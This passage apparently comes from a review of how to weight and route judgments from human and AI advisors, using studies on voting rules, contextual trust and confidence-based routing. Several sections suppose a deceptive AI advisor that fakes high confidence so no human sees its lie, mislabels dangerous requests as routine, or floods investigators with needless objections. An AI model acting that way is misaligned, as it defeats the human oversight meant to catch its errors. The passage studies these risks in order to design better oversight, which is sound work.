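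If those questions were ordinary deletion requests, only about one would be harmful, and the test would show almost nothing about how the advisor handles harmful requests. A single accuracy figure can also hide a large difference between how much an advisor's approval and its objection should count. For example, a lenient judge like the ones AICET described approves 96 percent of correct outputs and catches 25 percent of incorrect ones. Its approval should get a weight of ln(0.96/0.75), or 0.25, and its objection a weight of ln(0.25/0.04), or 1.83, so an objection should count about seven times as much as an approval.

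When nobody knows the answers, one can estimate each advisor's accuracy from how often that advisor agrees with the majority. Shapley and Grofman cite work showing that this method closely approximates the right weights under reasonable assumptions. They also mention that Nicholas Miller scored a group's most popular answers to an exam as if they were one person's, and that the result was well above the group's average.

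Weighting advisors by how often they agree with the majority works when they answer independently, like students who sit an exam separately, but it can go badly wrong when some advisors are copies. If two of three advisors are copies of one model, they are the majority on every question, so their estimated weight is infinite. The third advisor, the bookkeeper, loses credit whenever the copies are wrong and the bookkeeper is right.

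Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing a voting rule after using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes. This seems sensible, though the benefit over a plain majority vote may be small. They trained a program to choose the rule and gave it 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight sets of factual questions, and it chose a plain majority vote every time.

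### Trust that depends on the subject

Most methods also assume that an advisor is equally reliable on every subject. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies evaluators who are truthful when little is at stake and biased when it matters, which it calls the "Jekyll & Hyde" problem. A single trust score averages the two behaviors, so it is too low for harmless questions and too high for critical ones.

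In one simulation, an agent learned from ten evaluators. Two were honest, three told the truth in half of the situations and reversed it in the other half, and five praised everything. The average, median and majority of their evaluations were all misleading.

Their algorithm learns to predict from the features of a situation whether each evaluator will be truthful there, and weights that evaluator's feedback accordingly. It can do this because it sees the true answer on a small, random share of steps. Its total loss levelled off at around 100, while a method that used the median ended above 1,900. Checking 5 percent of steps worked about as well as checking all of them, but checking less than 1 percent was too little.

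Their analysis also shows that trusting a lying evaluator does more harm than distrusting an honest one. The first mistake leaves an error that more data won't remove, while the second only slows learning, because the agent has less information to use. A designer who is unsure about an AI advisor therefore has some reason to give it too little weight rather than too much.

The simulation is a weak guide to rare deception. The part-time liars lied in half of all situations, so the agent had thousands of lies to learn from. If an AI advisor lies once, a 5 percent check will miss the lie 19 times out of 20, and the agent will have no earlier lie to learn from. The rewards also stay between 0 and 1 at every step, so one disastrous mistake lowers the agent's score no more than an ordinary bad one. The agent ended up trusting the part-time liars about as little as the evaluators who praised everything,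 so the algorithm may have learned mainly to ignore them rather than to use them where they were honest.

Real advisors seem to need different weights on different questions. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, people and Sonnet marked possible answers to questions about culture as true or false, and usually only one answer per question was true. When Sonnet marked exactly one answer as true and people disagreed, Sonnet was right 133 times and people 20 times. When Sonnet marked several as true, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. A designer who knew this could give people very little weight in the first case and most of the weight in the second.

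In the server case, the bookkeeper should get a high weight on folders that contain accounts and a low one on program code. But "tmp_archive" looks like a folder of temporary files. To apply the right weight, the agent would already have to know that the folder contained the accounts, and then it wouldn't need to ask.

### Routing

A system can choose between the human answer and the AI answer on each question instead of adding votes together. This is called routing, and it usually relies on the AI's confidence, with a person deciding only when that confidence is low. People then have to read only a small share of the questions.

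Jain and colleagues raised accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent by sending people the 280 sentences on which no more than 62 percent of the AI's usable samples agreed. Accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when those people also saw the AI's evidence. In the later round, which used more practised raters, accuracy with routing to unaided people was 90.3 percent.

This was possible because the AI's confidence was well calibrated, meaning it was right about as often as its confidence suggested, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the majority answer of unaided people was right 71.3 percent of the time. That difference of about 30 sentences accounts for the whole gain of 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 62 percent cut-off after seeing which ones worked best on these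 sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

Even here, people never saw about 125 of the AI's 236 or so mistakes, because they were on sentences where it was confident.

Routing helped much less in the study by Xu and colleagues. It raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. A system that picked a correct answer whenever either the people or the AI gave one (the oracle ceiling) would have scored 77.8 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for the AI alone. Routing therefore captured less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

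The AI's confidence was useless for routing on the three deception tests. A good confidence score should usually be higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. On a sample of questions from all the datasets, this was true of the best score 81 percent of the time, but on the deception tests every score did about as well as chance.

An AI can be perfectly calibrated and still give a router no basis for choosing which answers to send to a person. Suppose an AI reports 95 percent confidence in every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. Recalibrating it to report 60 percent every time would make it perfectly calibrated, but the router couldn't use those scores to choose between answers because they would all be the same.

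Shi and colleagues ran the widest test of routing, covering 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method, and pairing of people with a model. For each combination they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which should favour routing. Even so, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source. The oracle ceiling for people and Sonnet was 78.0 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for Sonnet alone, so a router that always picked the right source would have gained 12.7 points.

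Combining people and AI did help in some cases, which the average doesn't show. On factual questions that needed a web search, routing between people and Sonnet raised accuracy from 81.2 to 86.2 percent, which fits Jain and colleagues' result. But Gemini alone got 89.2 percent of those questions right, so changing the model would have helped more than adding people.

The failures were concentrated in the tasks that matter most for a safety pool. On three datasets about unsafe robot tasks, lying and sabotage, about 59 percent of the human answers that could have corrected the AI were used by none of the three routing methods that Shi and colleagues compared. On the other five datasets, the figure was 3 or 4 percent. In the unsafe robot tasks, the AI often gave the same wrong answer in all five samples, which counted as complete confidence. Ties in confidence went to the AI, and with Sonnet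 this blocked 39 correct human refusals.

Shi and colleagues also had a language model choose whether a person or an AI should answer each question, using rules based on Xu and colleagues' findings. On average, this did no better than the AI alone. Adding worked examples to the instructions changed the model's choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. The model described these puzzles as careful routine work under one version of the instructions and as formal reasoning under the other.

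A deceptive AI makes the problem worse, because its own confidence determines whether a person sees the question. It can report 99 percent confidence in a lie, or repeat the lie in every sample. A router could instead use signs of error in the model's internal activity, which is presumably harder to fake. Shi and colleagues tried several versions of this on a small Qwen model, and none consistently beat the better of the two sources. For now, routing by confidence is a good way to save human time when the AI is honest and well calibrated, but it offers little protection against a dishonest one.

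### A minimum weight for people

A designer who doesn't trust the estimated weights could guarantee human advisors a minimum share of the weight. In a pool of one bookkeeper and two AI advisors, if any two advisors outweigh the third, the rule is a majority vote whatever the exact weights, so a small minimum changes nothing. A minimum large enough for the bookkeeper to outweigh both AI advisors together lets the bookkeeper decide everything, including approving a deletion that both AI advisors reject.

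A larger pool allows a rule between these extremes. Suppose it has three copies of an AI that is right 95 percent of the time and four independent people who are each right 70 percent of the time. If the people can overrule the copies only when all four agree, they would correct about 24 percent of the copies' mistakes and wrongly overrule them on 0.8 percent of the questions the copies got right. Overall accuracy would rise from 95.0 to 95.4 percent. The correct weights would give the same result, but this rule doesn't require anyone to notice that the three AI advisors are copies. The drawback is that four people have to judge every question for a gain of less than half a percentage point.

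### A veto on grave actions

Another option is to give the bookkeeper a veto only over actions where a mistake would do great harm. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* shows that the best voting rule depends on the decision maker's priorities as well as the advisors' skill, and that it can require more than a simple majority. The earlier calculation with β led to the same conclusion for harmful deletions.

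Suppose 300 of 10,000 requests would delete the only copy of something. The bookkeeper reads those 300 and wrongly objects to at most about 60, which is far less disruptive than giving the bookkeeper a veto over all 10,000.

But somebody has to define which actions are grave, and harmful actions outside that definition get no human check. If the agent cuts the time the company keeps backups from 90 days to seven, the setting is easy to change back, but the deleted backups are gone. The AI advisors shouldn't decide which requests count as grave, since a corrupt one could label a dangerous request as routine. A simple program that checks whether each file has a second copy would do this better, even if it is sometimes wrong.

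### Disagreement as a reason to investigate

Another option is to pause and find out more when advisors disagree, without deciding in advance whom to believe. In Shi and colleagues' data, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of questions, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5 percent. The two therefore disagreed on at least 28 percent of questions, and when exactly one of them was right, it was the people 45 percent of the time. Because those odds are so close, it makes little sense to accept either side's answer automatically.

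If an investigation always found the right answer, this rule would reach the oracle ceiling that the routers fell far short of. A router has to guess from the advisors' confidence which one is right, while an investigator can check the evidence. Many questions have no such evidence, though, and investigating a dispute about fairness or about which of two replies is better may only produce another opinion.

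The server pool would save the accounts as often as it does when everyone has a veto, as long as the investigation is reliable. A needless objection would delay a request instead of blocking it permanently. But at the earlier error rates, about 3,100 of 10,000 requests would need investigating. At ten minutes each, that is more than 500 hours, or about three months for one full-time employee. The bookkeeper would also have to read the requests, because the pool would miss the common cause if only disagreements between the AI advisors triggered an investigation. A corrupt AI advisor could add to the workload by objecting to harmless requests until the investigators started to rush.

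Investigations do have a lasting benefit, because each one produces a question with a known answer. Over time, the company would learn how often the bookkeeper is right when the AI advisors disagree with them, and on which kinds of folder, and could use this to set better weights. Investigating only disagreements would not reveal the mistakes that all three advisors make together, so the company should also check a random sample of the requests on which they agree. Checking 5 percent of these, the share that was enough in Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation, would add about 340 investigations. Of the 100 harmful requests, about one would have fooled all three advisors, and the sample would have a one in twenty chance of including it.
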